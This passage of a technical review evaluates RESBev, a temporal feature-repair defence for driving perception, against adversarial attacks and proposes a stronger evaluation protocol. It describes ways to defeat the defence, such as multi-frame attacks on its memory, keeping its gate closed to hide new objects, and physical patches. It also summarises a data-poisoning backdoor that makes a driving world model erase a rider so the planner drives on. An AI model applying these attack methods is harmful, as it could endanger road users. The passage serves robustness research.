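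2. Over 50 frames, recursive reconstruction amounts to one extremely deep network, in which gradients can vanish or explode.

### Warning signs in the published scores

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that often accompany obfuscated gradients. The published results bear on three of them.

| Warning sign | RESBev's results |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more harm than iterative ones | Repaired LSS scores 28.42% under FGSM and 31.47% under PGD |
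| Attacks without access to the model do more harm than attacks with access | Not among the three attacks |
| Even an unlimited attack sometimes fails | Not among the three attacks |
| Random search finds failures that gradient attacks miss | Random noise lowers repaired LSS to 28.27%, below its PGD score |
| A larger budget doesn't help the attacker | Repaired SimpleBEV rises under PGD from 30.84% to 31.68% and 32.42% as the attack gets stronger |

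The noise result is the weakest of these signs because the fourth sign concerns random changes within the attack budget, and the noise corruption may change pixels far more than that budget allows.

The first sign is stronger evidence. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and it does on every host at every published strength when there is no repair. With repair, FGSM does more damage than PGD on LSS at all three strengths, by about 3 points. The PGD implementation is evidently effective against the host alone, but something changes once RESBev is attached.

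One plausible explanation is that Zhuo and colleagues computed the attacks on the host alone. The extra steps of PGD would then tailor the change more closely to the host, and it may lose its effect when RESBev alters the features. In that case RESBev isn't masking gradients, because the attacker never used RESBev's gradients. Alternatively, the gradients did pass through RESBev and PGD got stuck. Either explanation would mean that the test underestimates what an attacker can do.

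There may also be a benign reason why repaired LSS does better under PGD (31.47%) than in fog (28.39%). An attacked image looks almost the same as a clean one, so it still contains far more of the scene than a foggy image, and a module trained on PGD examples might learn to recover some of it. But SimpleBEV does worse under PGD (31.65%) than in fog (33.76%), so this explanation doesn't extend to it.

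The fifth sign must be interpreted more carefully when a defence uses past frames. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace an ordinary image classifier's entire input, so the attack should always succeed. A system that ignores the current frame is immune to this attack. A closed gate would therefore produce nearly flat scores like those of GaussianLSS, which falls only from 31.21% to 31.02% as PGD gets stronger.

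SimpleBEV's score rises to 32.42% under the strongest attack, away from its prediction-only score of 30.11%. This is harder to explain by the gate closing further as attacks get stronger, because that would move the score towards 30.11%.

The attack itself might be the source of the extra accuracy. PGD usually uses the annotated vehicle map to raise the loss, so the pattern it adds to the images depends on where the vehicles are. A stronger attack makes this pattern easier to detect, and a module trained on such images could learn to read the vehicles' positions from it. This effect, called label leaking, is mainly known from one-step attacks. It is therefore less likely with PGD, and SimpleBEV shows no clear rise in accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack. Computing the attack from the model's own output instead of the annotations would be a simple check.

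Chance is another possibility. The rise is only 1.6 points, it appears in one host, and a second training run might not reproduce it.

None of this proves that the defence fails. Athalye and colleagues note that the five signs may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against treating them as a conclusive test, as had become common. GaussianLSS scores slightly lower under PGD than under FGSM, as expected, but that doesn't rule out gradient obfuscation.

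### Attacks that last longer than one frame

An attacker who knows that a system relies on memory has reason to target the memory. The gate can then provide much less protection than it does in a single frame. Suppose each attacked frame would change a cell's vehicle score by *d* with the gate fully open, and a share ρ of any existing error survives each new prediction. After *k* attacked frames the error is

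$$e_k=\alpha d\,\frac{1-\rho^k}{1-\rho}$$

With α = 0.1, *d* = −2 and ρ = 0.9, the gate blocks 90% of the attack in each frame, so the first frame lowers the score by only 0.2. The drop reaches 1.3 after ten frames and eventually approaches 2, the same drop a single frame would cause without a gate, so the gate only delays the attack's full effect.

The published runs of 10 and 50 frames show little sign of such a build-up. This is mildly encouraging, because attacks on the host presumably push the same vehicles off the map in every frame. But a change chosen to damage the current map may not survive the next prediction. The runs would be a stronger test if the attacker had optimised all the frames together for their effect on the last one.

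False content can also outlast the attack. With ρ = 0.9, an error takes about seven clean frames to shrink by half, or 3.5 seconds at two frames per second. During that time, the car could brake for a vehicle that isn't there or fail to brake for one that RESBev has removed from its memory, unless the gate lets the clean frames correct the map.

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, surveys attacks on camera-based machines, including stickers on traffic signs and printed patches that mislead a network. A physical patch on the back of a van appears in every frame and moves across the grid exactly as the ego-motion predicts, so comparing past and present does not reveal it. If the patch stops the host from detecting the van, the van is missing from the history as well.

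RESBev isn't designed to correct errors caused by a patch on a real object, such as a van. It learns to reproduce the host model's features for clean images, including any mistakes, and an unaltered photograph of the patched van counts as clean. A method that repairs features using earlier ones can help against an intermittent disturbance, but it treats a consistent deception as part of the scene.

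Newly arrived objects are the easiest to hide because the history contains no trace of them. To hide one, an attacker only needs to keep the gate closed and doesn't have to fool the task head.

### Attacks on larger driving world models

Two studies from 2026 directly attacked world models for driving. Neither tested a repair module, but both show how a false prediction can affect the rest of a driving system.

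In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in VaViM, a model that predicts the next frames of a front-camera video. A planning network, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal features to choose the car's path. By tampering with VaViM's training data, they taught it to predict that an oncoming delivery rider with a particular appearance would vanish from the road. The model behaves normally until such a rider appears.

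| Outcome when the rider is visible in all four input frames | Clean training data | 5% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all predicted frames | 18.8% | 92.5% |
| Planner drives on when it should slow down or stop | 17.5% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 86.2% |

Shuai and colleagues did not alter the planner's training data, so the unsafe paths came from the features it received. Ordinary checks did not reveal the attack, because on scenes without the trigger the altered model produced slightly more realistic images than the clean one, and the planned paths were slightly closer to the recorded ones.

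The effect was stronger when the rider was visible in all four input frames (92.5%) than when some frames didn't show the trigger (78.4%). This is a warning for any defence that treats consistency over time as a sign of truth, because consistent evidence made this attack work better. The trigger wasn't perfectly selective. A rider in blue vanished in 34.2% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%, though without a clean baseline for those two, it's hard to know how much of this the tampering caused.

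The results without an attack are also relevant to RESBev. Even with no attack, the model lost the rider in almost a fifth of cases. The study covers only one system and one kind of trigger, and the planned paths never affected what the camera recorded next.

*When World Models Dream Wrong* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacks two video generators, DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, while they are running. Both take a road map and 3D boxes around road users as input, and small changes to those inputs altered the content of the video without making it look much worse. In one case, an oncoming bus became a truck. On DriveDreamer2, human raters judged 55% of the targeted attacks successful, while GPT-5 judged 30% successful. The paper doesn't give a rate for unattacked videos, so some of the apparent successes may be faults that the generator produces anyway.

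The harm to other systems was modest. A 3D detector had an NDS of 41.6 when Guo and colleagues added 800 attacked frames to its training data, compared with 43.5 when they added clean generated frames from the same model. In a planning test with DriveDreamer, the average path error rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres and the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.19%.

RESBev's predictor has a much smaller attack surface than any of these models. The whole module adds about 15 million parameters to BEVFormer. It predicts once, about half a second ahead, and then receives a new frame, which can restore a lost rider if the gate lets the new data through. It doesn't generate images through many denoising steps that an attacker could steer, and it takes no road map or object boxes as input.

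RESBev is still exposed to a counterpart of both kinds of attack. It learns from recorded pairs of frames how scenes develop, so altered recordings could teach it that certain objects disappear. The task loss would penalise this only if the annotations still contained those objects. Besides the images, RESBev's only external input is the ego-motion. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues mention false GPS signals and forged messages on a vehicle's internal network as well-studied threats with fairly mature countermeasures. If such an attack changed the measured motion by one metre, the whole prior would shift by two cells, and the model would have to correct the shift using the current frame.

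### Adversarial training as the alternative

The standard alternative is to train the model on attacks computed against its current weights. With θ for the weights and δ for the attacker's change, this means solving

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss caused by the worst change within the budget. In practice, PGD approximates this inner maximum. Ten PGD steps add ten gradient calculations to each update, which is a lot of computation for a host that processes six camera images.

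Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy against attacks with a budget of about 8/255. Their new attacks reduced four of the seven defences that did have obfuscated gradients to 0%. But 47% is far below the 95% that an ordinary network achieves on clean CIFAR-10 images, and training on one kind of change gave only limited protection against others. These results are old and come from small images, so they show what kind of evidence adversarial training can produce but can't predict its IoU on a driving grid.

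Zhuo and colleagues dismiss adversarial training because it handles only specific corruptions and doesn't generalise, yet RESBev also trains on FGSM and PGD examples. If the gradients for these attacks are computed through the module as it learns, RESBev is itself a form of adversarial training with a memory added. If they are computed through the host model alone, the module learns to resist attacks that don't adapt to it, which is easier and less valuable.

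The two methods could also be combined. Adversarial training would make the host's features harder to disturb, and predicting features from clean history would limit the damage when an attack still succeeds. If the cameras had been under attack since the car set off, only adversarial training would help, because there would be no clean history to predict from.

### The test that would settle the claim

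A convincing test would measure the lowest score an attacker can force when the attack covers the current frame and the *k* frames before it:

$$S(\epsilon,k)=\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta_{t-k}\rVert_\infty,\dots,\lVert\delta_t\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\operatorname{IoU}\big(H(\hat f_t),y_t\big)\Big]$$

With *k* = 0, this is the case of a clean history. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so the experiment has to search for it as hard as possible:

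1. Give the attacker the weights of both the host and RESBev, and compute the gradient through the entire system, including the gate and any earlier attacked frames.
2. Run PGD until the loss stops rising, from several starting points, and publish the loss curves. Use more than one loss, in case one of them produces poor gradients.
3. Add attacks that don't need gradients, such as random search and changes transferred from another model. If these do more harm than PGD, the PGD attack isn't good enough.
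4. Increase the budget well beyond the published range, and increase *k* from 0 to at least ten frames.
5. Run attacks of the same strength on the unrepaired host, an adversarially trained host, and RESBev with its gate fixed at zero.
6. Report vehicles that have just entered the scene separately, and repeat the training to show how much the scores vary.

Most of these checks are routine. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), for example, goes through the checklist from Carlini and colleagues item by item, reporting PGD with 20 and 100 steps, C&W, a transfer attack, random search and a plot showing that PGD converged. RESBev's tests already meet one item on the checklist because they include C&W, which wasn't used in training.

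The result for *k* = 0 would be easy to interpret, because the prediction alone provides a fixed reference of 30.11%. If SimpleBEV with RESBev stays above that under the strongest attack found, the gate works and the reconstructor is worth having. If it drops towards the 12% that SimpleBEV scores without repair, the attacker can force the gate open, and the car would be safer using the prediction alone during an attack. For larger *k*, 30.11% is no longer a fixed reference, because the attacker can also change the history the prediction depends on. The comparison with the adversarially trained host would then show whether memory still helps or has become another point of attack.
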